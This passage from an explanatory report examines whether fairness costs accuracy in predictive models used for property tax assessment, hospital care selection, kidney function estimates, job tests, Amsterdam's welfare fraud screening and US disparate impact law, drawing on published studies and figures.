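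The researchers then built two models for each of 2,059 counties, to vary the amount of information while keeping the county the same. Both used LASSO, a form of linear regression that shrinks or drops features that contribute little. The sparse model used three facts about each property, such as its size, age and building quality. The rich model added one to 12 more, depending on what the county's records contained. Both also used the timing of each sale. The researchers trained the models on earlier sales and tested them on sales from the most recent year.

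Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The one exception may be a chance result, given the number of counties tested.

The last comparison used current assessments. For 1,619 counties, the researchers trained a random forest to predict sale prices from the county's assessed value and the date of sale. They trained another that also used Census data on the few surrounding streets, including income, education, age and unemployment but not race. They tried to leave out the 17 states with caps, where the law would keep many assessments below market value even with a good model.

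| Comparison | Counties tested | Both goals changed significantly | Both improved | Tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three property features, then more | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Current assessments, then Census data added | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

Census data tended to lower the values of cheap homes and raise those of expensive ones. This spread the values out, which the formula links with greater fairness. In Franklin County, Ohio, the average percentage error fell by 4.4 points and the PRD by 0.016. The tradeoffs could be very small. In Queens, New York, the error fell by 0.9 points while the PRD rose by 0.003. (New York is on the researchers' list of excluded states, so either that list or the list of nine counties contains a mistake.)

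These counts include only counties where both measures changed by more than chance would explain. In the other 1,381 counties in the Census comparison, the test didn't detect a change in both. Smith and colleagues recommend Census data because it costs almost nothing to add, but their results support a clear gain on both goals in about one in seven counties.

### Results by neighbourhood race and income

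Adding Census data lowered assessed values, on average, in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and raised them elsewhere. It also tended to lower values in poorer neighbourhoods and raise them in richer ones. Accuracy improved across the range of neighbourhoods. Error fell by the largest percentage in low-income areas, and by a slightly larger percentage in mostly Black areas than elsewhere.

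The data don't include individual owners' race or income. A lower average in a mostly Black neighbourhood could come from lower values for its non-Black residents, so Smith and colleagues treat these results as a starting point for further work.

### Is the sale price the right answer?

All of these comparisons treat the sale price as the home's true value. Some of the variation in prices comes from luck or bargaining skill, which makes fair assessments look regressive. Suppose two identical homes are each worth $200,000, but one sells for $190,000 and the other for $210,000. An assessor who correctly values each at $200,000 will appear to have overtaxed the cheaper one and undertaxed the other. Smith and colleagues accept that this distorts the level of the log coefficient, but argue that the distortion cancels out when they compare two models on the same sales, as long as it doesn't depend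 on the model.

Racial bias in the housing market is a more serious problem. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that appraisals undervalue homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods by as much as 23% compared with similar homes elsewhere. If bias lowers a home's price from $200,000 to $160,000, a model that predicts the price accurately will reproduce the bias. For property tax, however, this helps the owner whom the bias harmed. If the county valued the home at $200,000, the owner would pay too much tax until the sale and then lose money on it. Predicting the lower price corrects the tax but does not restore the lost wealth.

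The sales records also contain errors. Smith and colleagues bought theirs from Cotality, a company that compiles them from local governments. In *Hidden Errors in Big Data*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compared Cotality's data for Cook County with the county's own records for 2018 to 2021. They could match only 85% of the county's 153,044 sales. About 1.5% of the matched sales had prices wrong by more than 5%, and in more than half of these, Cotality's price was exactly two-thirds of the real one. This is probably because Cotality sometimes calculates a price from the local tax on the sale, and towns in Cook County set that tax at different rates.

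Cotality's data also contained fewer very cheap homes, and they made Cook County's assessments look less regressive on two measures, the log coefficient and the PRD, than they were. The national study may therefore understate regressivity in some counties. This is less of a problem for its comparisons between models, because both models in each pair used the same sales.

### What a weak baseline can and can't show

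A model that uses only three facts about a home leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a county with such a model can improve both accuracy and fairness whether or not there is a tradeoff at the frontier. Comparing with current assessments is more useful to a county deciding what to do next, but it doesn't show where the frontier is either. The baseline in that comparison is a random forest that predicts prices from the county's assessments, rather than the assessments themselves, so it may have corrected some of their errors before the Census data was added.

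Smith and colleagues grant this, and call it an open question whether assessment models eventually reach a frontier where the two goals conflict.

A short proof in Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, helps explain why the two goals improved together so often. Split the logarithm of each home's price into f, the best possible prediction from the available features, and u, the part those features can't explain. The two parts are uncorrelated, because otherwise someone could use f to improve the prediction. If a county values homes at f, its error is f − s = −u, and so

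cov(error, s) = cov(−u, f + u) = −var(u).

Dividing by var(s) gives the log coefficient, which equals minus the share of price variation that the features leave unexplained. If the features explain 80%, the coefficient is −0.2. Adding a feature that raises the explained share to 90% brings the coefficient to −0.1 and halves the average squared error. For models of this ideal kind, better information always improves both accuracy and fairness.

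The proof did not guarantee that 907 of 908 counties would improve in both accuracy and fairness, because real models fall short of the ideal and Smith and colleagues used other measures. But their result is close to what the proof suggests would happen when a model is given more information, and it provides little evidence about what happens when there is no more information to add.

At that point a tradeoff does appear, at least when values are measured in logarithms. Suppose the features explain 80% of the variation and the county can't get any more features. To make its assessments less regressive, it has to lower its below-average predictions and raise its above-average ones.

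| Stretch | Log coefficient | Average squared error, as a share of price variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | 0.200 |
| 12.5% | −0.10 | 0.213 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.250 |

No other predictions from the same features reach these log coefficients with less squared error. Halving the regressivity raises the error by about 6%, and removing all of it raises the error by 25%. The first reductions add little error because they move predictions only slightly from their most accurate values. Removing all the regressivity may go too far, since some of the unexplained variation is bargaining luck that a county shouldn't try to tax.

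### A test from a strong baseline

Acevedo Villena and colleagues, who include two staff members of the Cook County Assessor's Office, tested what happens when the starting model is already good. The office uses LightGBM, a method that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers rebuilt the office's system with 95 features, including Census data, then trained it on 344,607 sales and tested it on 38,290 later ones. They compared it with a linear model and with versions of LightGBM with an added penalty for regressivity.

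The table includes price-related bias (PRB), roughly the proportional change in the ratio each time a home's value doubles. Assessors aim to keep it between −0.05 and 0.05.

| | Linear model | LightGBM, no penalty | LightGBM, moderate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in dollars | $90,092 | $75,976 | $75,468 |
| Typical error in logarithms | 0.322 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| PRD | 1.042 | 1.069 | 1.049 |
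| PRB | −0.016 | −0.088 | −0.045 |

LightGBM's average error was 16% smaller than the linear model's, but its values were more regressive. Smith and colleagues saw the opposite in nearly every county, probably because they gave their models more information, while here the main change was the type of model. The linear model's values were probably more spread out, which makes them less regressive even when they are less accurate. The researchers also prepared the features differently for the linear model, so the type of model may not explain the whole gap.

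The penalty in the table gives more weight in training to homes whose prices are far from the average. It nearly halved the PRB but raised the error measured in logarithms, which LightGBM is trained to minimise, by 3.1%. On sales from 2025, it reduced the PRB by 39% and raised that error by 1.7%. The error measured in dollars fell slightly both times, but this is partly because the overall level of the values changed, so it isn't good evidence that the penalty improved the model.

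Another penalty, applied directly to the link between errors and prices, cut the PRB by about a quarter with almost no change in the error in logarithms. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. The strongest version of the weighting penalty raised the average error to $82,094 and made the values slightly progressive.

Acevedo Villena and colleagues repeated the test in eight other counties, using data from another company. In all eight, both penalties reduced regressivity and raised the error in logarithms by 0.2% to 11.1%. The tradeoff that Smith and colleagues rarely found is therefore real for a good model with fixed information. Its size depends on how much regressivity a county wants to remove, and at moderate levels it may not appear when error is measured in dollars.

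In July 2026 the Cook County office added one of the penalties as an option in its public software. The tests measure the model's values, not the assessments the office has issued, so the penalty's effect on tax bills is still unknown.

### Reform in Cook County

Cook County, which includes Chicago, is also the best-documented case of a county replacing its old system. Officials there had a history of taking bribes to lower the assessments of valuable properties. A 2018 study by the Civic Consulting Alliance found assessments more regressive than industry standards allow, with a PRB of −0.24 in Chicago, according to The Lansing Journal's *Cook County Assessor’s Office releases Civic Consulting Alliance study* (2018). The assessor's office kept using an outdated model for years after Berry, a University of Chicago professor and one of Smith's co-authors, had helped it build a better one, according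 to University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment*.

Under a new assessor, Fritz Kaegi, the office tried linear and tree-based models in 2019 and 2020 and introduced a county-wide LightGBM model in 2021. Before the reform, the county assessed the cheapest 5% of homes at 125% of their sale prices and the most expensive 5% at 82%, according to the news story *University of Chicago study shows Kaegi has ‘dramatically reduced’ residential assessment regressivity* (2025). Berry evaluated the results of the reform in 2025 and concluded that the office had made substantial progress in correcting this disparity.

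Berry had worked with the office under an earlier assessor, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. But a 2026 working paper by Liu, which Acevedo Villena and colleagues describe, also found that assessments became less regressive after 2021. The office began using richer data along with the new model, so neither study can show how much the model contributed.

The amount of money involved is less certain. *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2025) describes the $1.9 billion as tax that middle- and lower-income homeowners would have paid under the old system. *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (The Real Deal, 2025) describes the same figure as the amount the old system shifted between 2010 and 2018. Smith and colleagues, citing Berry's evaluation, report a saving of over $1 billion for owners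 in the bottom 70% of the price range.

Cook County is not a clear case of accuracy and fairness improving together, either. According to Wirepoints' *Study finds Kaegi has improved fairness in Cook County property assessments*, Berry found that the county increasingly assessed homes below their sale prices on average. In the formula above, this is bias, which adds to the error without making assessments more regressive. If a county assesses every home 10% too low and adjusts the tax rate to raise the same amount from homeowners, each pays the same as before.

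Under-assessment and appeals both matter more when homes share the tax with businesses. Appeals can undo part of what a model achieves. A study by the assessors' professional association found that Cook County's 2019 assessments met the association's standard for equity before appeals. The Board of Review, a separate elected body that hears appeals, then made decisions that favoured higher-valued properties, according to *New Study Shows 2019 Cook County Property Tax Assessments Met Standards* from the Cook County Assessor's Office.

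The largest shift was from businesses to homes. The Cook County Treasurer's Office calculated that appeals lowered business property taxes by more than $3 billion for tax years 2021 to 2023, and that most of that tax burden moved to residential properties. The board has since made smaller cuts to commercial values in the northern suburbs, 14% in 2025 compared with 20% in 2022. Even so, *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, reports that the residential share of the tax base there was the highest since the Assessor's Office began tracking it in 2019.

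In December 2025, Chicago homeowners faced record tax bill increases, the largest of them in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In *Assessor Kaegi, South and West Side Community Leaders Urge Legislature to Pass* (2025), the Cook County Assessor's Office blamed the board's cuts for large commercial buildings. This is one side of a dispute between two elected offices. Kaegi wanted better data, and Pat Hynes, who ran against him for assessor, also called for better data collection and record keeping, according to the Civic Federation's *The Future of Property Tax Assessments*.

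## Systems in use: patient care, kidney function, job tests and welfare checks

Unlike the evaluations of Cook County's reform, a study of a hospital algorithm could isolate the effect of changing the label, because it kept the patients, features and training method the same.

### Patient care: predicting illness instead of spending

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use algorithms to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used, drawing on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Auerbach and colleagues later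 ran their test on the same algorithm.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward the 3% of patients with the highest scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the scores predicted illness less well. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system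 and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending includes the effects of all these factors on spending.

A count of diagnoses is also an imperfect label, because people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. The researchers therefore looked at blood tests and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so the difference in illness doesn't depend on how doctors record diagnoses.

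To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
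| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The switch made the model about a quarter worse at finding future spending but about 40% better at finding illness, so whether fairness lowered accuracy depends on which the hospital wanted to find.

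A hospital that cares only about money also has a reason to change the label. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes mainly work by preventing crises that would put patients in hospital, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. The most useful label for such a hospital is therefore probably avoidable spending. A model that predicts avoidable spending finds more of it than the total-spending model, and also selects more Black patients. Predicting chronic conditions instead does involve a tradeoff, because the share of avoidable spending found falls by 3.3 points.

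This study measures fairness by whether patients with the same score are equally ill. Using demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would lead to a different conclusion. All three models selected Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample, at a higher rate than white patients, and the total-spending model came closest to parity.

The study's abstract reports a much larger effect, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation. The researchers took the original algorithm's list and replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. To do this, they used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

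Doctors made the final choice about who entered the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In a simulation, picking patients at random from those with similar scores gave 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health gave 29.2%. The comparison is rough because enrolment also depended on factors the simulation left out, such as which clinic a patient used.

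The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With Obermeyer and colleagues, it then tried a label that combined health with spending, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because this test also used existing records, none of these results show whether patients chosen under a new label would become healthier, and extra nursing doesn't necessarily help the sickest patients most.

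### Kidney function: removing race and adding a blood test

American laboratories replaced their old formula for kidney function, and the effect on accuracy depended on which blood tests the new one used. Doctors judge kidneys by how fast they filter blood, called the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). Measuring it directly is slow and usually involves injecting a tracer, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter slowly. The formula is a regression with a handful of terms. It is much simpler than a machine-learning model, but removing a term can make it less accurate in the same way.

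The 2009 formula that most laboratories used multiplied the estimated filtration rate by 1.159 for Black patients. In the studies behind it, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 2.0 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula gives 41 if he is Black and 35 if he isn't. The 2021 formula gives 38 in both cases.

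Small differences matter near a cut-off. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney filtration rate falls to 20. Under the old formula, the same blood test result gave a white patient a rate of 18 and a Black patient of the same age and sex a rate of 21.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. It recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a creatinine formula without race, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists. The task force relied mainly on *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), in which Inker and colleagues fitted new formulas and tested them on 4,050 people from separate studies, 14% of whom were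 Black.

In the table, a positive error means the formula overestimated kidney function. Errors are medians in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The accuracy columns give the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate.

| Formula | Error, Black patients | Error, other patients | Accuracy, Black patients | Accuracy, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine and race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
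| 2021, creatinine without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

When kidney function was estimated from creatinine alone, removing race made the estimates slightly more accurate for Black patients and less accurate for everyone else. Overall accuracy among the people tested fell by about 2 points. The gap in accuracy between the groups almost disappeared, but the gap in median error more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.5, because the new formula underestimates kidney function for one group and overestimates it for the other. A hospital could therefore call the new formula fairer or less fair than the old one, depending on the metric.

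Cystatin C is a protein released by cells throughout the body, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Adding it made estimates more accurate than the old formula's in both groups and brought the gap in median error back to 3.0. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* also describes the combined formula as closer to measured kidney function, with less bias between race groups.

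The combined formula drops race and also adds another blood test, so comparing it with the old formula can't show how dropping race affects accuracy when both markers are available. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* summarises better evidence from Hsu and colleagues, who found that race made no difference to the accuracy of formulas based on cystatin C. For formulas based on creatinine, they judged the removal of race more harshly than Inker and colleagues did, reporting larger bias and poorer accuracy even after allowing for other influences on creatinine. Both teams favoured wider use of cystatin C. Race seems to have stood in for information that creatinine lacked, which is consistent with the proofs about missing inputs.

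"Within 30%" is a loose standard. For a patient whose true rate is 50, any estimate from 35 to 65 counts as accurate, even though doctors commonly treat 60 as the boundary for kidney disease. Cystatin C also costs more, fewer laboratories measure it, and inflammation or steroid treatment can change its level. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* adds that the studies behind these formulas mostly left out people with cancer.

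In Europe, by contrast, the laboratories' professional federation still supports the 2009 formula without the adjustment for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review about patients with diabetes. The federation also recommends more use of cystatin C. Without the adjustment, the 2009 formula remains accurate for most Europeans, but Inker and colleagues found that it underestimated Black patients' kidney function by 7.1, twice the error of the refitted formula.

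The clearest consequences so far concern transplants. The US transplant network barred formulas that include race in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and backdate their waiting time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time by mid-March, and that more than 2,800 of them had received a kidney. Some of those recipients would have received one anyway. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down.

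Other benefits and harms are harder to total. A lower estimate of kidney function can bring a Black patient earlier treatment, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce a drug's dose or rule the drug out. A higher estimate can delay diagnosis for patients of other races. Inker and colleagues projected that the new creatinine formula would raise the estimated number of Black Americans with kidney disease, while the combined formula would not.

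### Job tests: a tradeoff that extra information reduces but doesn't remove

Some of the best predictors of job performance also show large average differences between racial groups, a problem that Pyburn, Ployhart and Kravitz (2008) called the diversity-validity dilemma. Employers have also looked for extra measures that would let them select fairly without predicting less well, but decades of research suggest that these measures only partly solve the problem.

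Validity here is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. It ranges from 0, when scores don't predict performance, to 1, when they predict it perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) put the validity of cognitive ability tests, which cover skills such as reasoning and arithmetic, at 0.51, and psychologists used that figure for many years. On that estimate, an employer that dropped ability tests would lose one of its best predictors of job performance.

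Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. Employers can rate the performance only of people they hired. If they hired those with high test scores, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which makes the correlation look too weak, so researchers scale it up. But in most of the studies, employers had tested existing staff hired in other ways, and Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers scaled up these results far too much. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disagree and think the new estimates are corrected too little. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024) later analysed studies from this century and estimated the correlation at 0.22.

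The table shows some of the 2022 review's estimates. The gap is the difference between white and Black people's average scores, in standard deviations.

| Method | Validity | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.10 |

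If scores follow a bell curve and the gap is 0.79 standard deviations, an employer that selects the top 20% of white applicants by ability test would select only about 5% of Black applicants. If it used a structured interview to select the same share of white applicants, it would select about 14% of Black applicants. Structured interviews also predict performance better, so an employer that relies on an ability test alone is well inside the Pareto frontier.

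A tradeoff appears when the employer combines methods. Suppose it adds an applicant's test and interview scores, with weights w₁ and w₂, and the two scores have a correlation of r. If their separate validities are v₁ and v₂, then

validity of the total = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r).

Substituting the two gaps for v₁ and v₂ gives the gap in the total score. The next table uses the estimates above and an assumed correlation of 0.2.

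| Weighting | Validity | Gap | Black applicants selected when 20% of white applicants are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.31 | 0.79 | 5% |
| Equal weights | 0.47 | 0.66 | 7% |
| Weights that predict performance best | 0.48 | 0.57 | 8% |
| Test counts a quarter as much as the interview | 0.46 | 0.40 | 11% |
| Interview only | 0.42 | 0.23 | 14% |

Going from the test alone to the best-predicting weights raises validity and narrows the gap between Black and white applicants. After that, each reduction in the gap lowers validity. The first reduction loses little, narrowing the gap by 30% while lowering validity by 4%. Dropping the test completely lowers validity by 12%, and Black applicants' selection rate is still only 71% of white applicants' rate.

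Employers can use more than two selection methods. Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024) analysed combinations of six, including ability tests, integrity tests and questionnaires about applicants' past experience. Leaving out ability tests had little or no effect on validity, because the other methods together supplied most of what the tests had added. It also greatly reduced the difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. But raising Black applicants' selection rate to four-fifths of white applicants' rate, a common benchmark in the United States, still required some loss of validity, though less than psychologists had thought.

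Wee, Newman and Joseph (2014) found in *More than g* that, for some types of job, changing the weights on the parts of an ability test could double the number of offers to minority applicants with no loss of expected performance. Their baseline weighted every part equally, which is seldom the best way to predict performance. In *Diversity Shrinkage*, Song, Wee and Newman (2017) showed that weights tuned on a small sample produce smaller gains in diversity among new applicants than in that sample.

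Biased labels could explain part of the dilemma. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that race and gender biases affect supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a test that predicts those ratings will look more useful than it is. However, Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003) found that more objective measures of performance show group differences at least as large as those in ratings, so supervisor bias is unlikely to explain the whole dilemma.

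The differences in job performance, roughly a third of a standard deviation, are still much smaller than those in ability scores. If a test has a validity of 0.31 and a score gap of 0.79 standard deviations, the expected difference in performance is 0.31 × 0.79, or about 0.24. An employer that hires strictly by test score will therefore turn away many Black applicants who would have done the job well.

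These estimates combine results from many employers, and nobody has tested every combination in a single company. They also leave out the cost of each method. An employer with 10,000 applicants can test them all cheaply but can't interview them all, and if it uses the test to decide whom to interview, the shortlist will already reflect most of the test's gap. Even so, the dilemma is strong evidence for a lasting tradeoff, because researchers have spent decades adding information and adjusting weights, and they have reduced the loss of validity without eliminating it.

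### Welfare checks: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had much less evidence when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports describes an unusually open test of the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' analyses itself and sent back the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

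Normally a caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center and based on a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

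Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Figures published by Lighthouse Reports for the model's first version show how much this choice mattered.

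| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. Equalizing the city's metric means wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group, but applicants who needed no investigation can still have different chances of being flagged depending on their group. These figures imply that about 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 34% of the non-Dutch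 ones.

In 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' errors instead affected women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

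### Reweighting the training data

The city then reweighted its training data by nationality. Suppose the records contain 100 people from each group, and investigators had found problems with 60 non-Western applicants and 40 Western ones. Counting each non-Western applicant with a problem as 0.83 of a person, and each without one as 1.25, gives that group a weighted total of 50 people with problems and 50 without. Swapping the two weights does the same for the Western group. Nationality and problems are then unrelated in the weighted data, so facts that reveal nationality are less useful to the model for predicting problems.

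After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants among the earlier applications. In the city's internal tests, it was 20% better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved a closer look. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, described the model as more effective than staff and more even-handed on almost every sensitive characteristic. The 20% figure compares the model with caseworkers, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, the model lost through reweighting.

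Two other gaps widened considerably, one in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong and one between full-time parents and other applicants. The impossibility theorems don't prove that every improvement on one metric must make another worse, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling the conflict between metrics mathematically guaranteed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data by nationality could still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

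### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in mid-2023, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

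The makeup of the training data probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training records came from people whose applications had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. Suppose a model finds half of the applications with problems and wrongly flags a quarter of the rest. If half of all applications have problems, the model flags 37.5% of all applications, and two in three of those flags are correct. If only 7% have problems, it still flags about 27%, but only about one flag in eight is correct. The pilot's results were not as bad as in this example. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

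The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting can overcorrect when new applicants differ from those in the training data, as two methods did in Wick and colleagues' simulations. The reversal could also be partly due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% relative difference would be about 18 people. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

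Published accounts disagree about how the pilot worked, which weakens the comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same people. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. The City of Amsterdam says an enforcement officer checked every flagged application before a full investigation began, and staff could still refer applications the model had passed.

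### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard for him to justify. Members of the project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the algorithm. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the whole project ended in autumn 2024. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

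Some objections would have applied however fair or accurate the model was. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The Smart Check pilot provides little evidence of a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, because the model did not clearly improve on caseworkers in either. It shows that a model can pass a fairness test on past applications and fail on new ones. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping the pilot left the caseworkers' own biases in place.

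In a 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city said it planned to measure those biases by adding random checks to the ones prompted by suspicion. Like the IRS's research audits, random checks would show how often people make mistakes when nobody has singled them out, which the records used to train Smart Check could not show.

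## Legal tests and public views of how much accuracy may be given up

Amsterdam's officials decided that Smart Check was too biased to keep. In the United States, a court can decide that a model used by an employer, landlord or lender is too biased, and it may have to consider whether a fairer model would have served the business equally well.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

US civil rights laws cover employment (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), housing (the Fair Housing Act) and credit (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or ECOA). All three forbid disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact needs no such intention. A practice that looks neutral, such as requiring a certain credit score, can still be illegal if it shuts out one group more than others without a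 good enough reason. A case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay a loan.
3. The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same need with less disparity between groups.

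The tradeoff between fairness and accuracy matters at the third step because the alternative may predict slightly worse. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) collects the different ways courts and agencies have described the standard. In a 1989 employment case, the Supreme Court said an alternative had to be "equally effective". The federal housing department rejected that phrase in 2013 and asked only whether another practice could serve the company's interests. The test in the official commentary on credit law was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. None of these standards sets a number for how much accuracy a company may have to give up.

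### Model multiplicity and a duty to search

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always a less discriminatory model that is equally accurate. They base this on model multiplicity, the finding that many models can be about equally accurate yet produce different decisions about individuals and groups.

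Suppose a lender has 50 applicants from each of two groups, and 25 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay a loan.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A: would repay, would default | 24, 6 | 20, 5 |
| Approved in group B: would repay, would default | 11, 4 | 15, 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rates, A and B | 60%, 30% | 50%, 40% |

Each model approves 45 people, of whom 35 would repay, so the lender has no business reason to prefer either. But the gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points with the first model and 10 with the second. A lender that checks only accuracy might choose the first, or might never train the second. Every choice in the pipeline rules out some models, and developers are unlikely to find the fairer ones unless they look for them.

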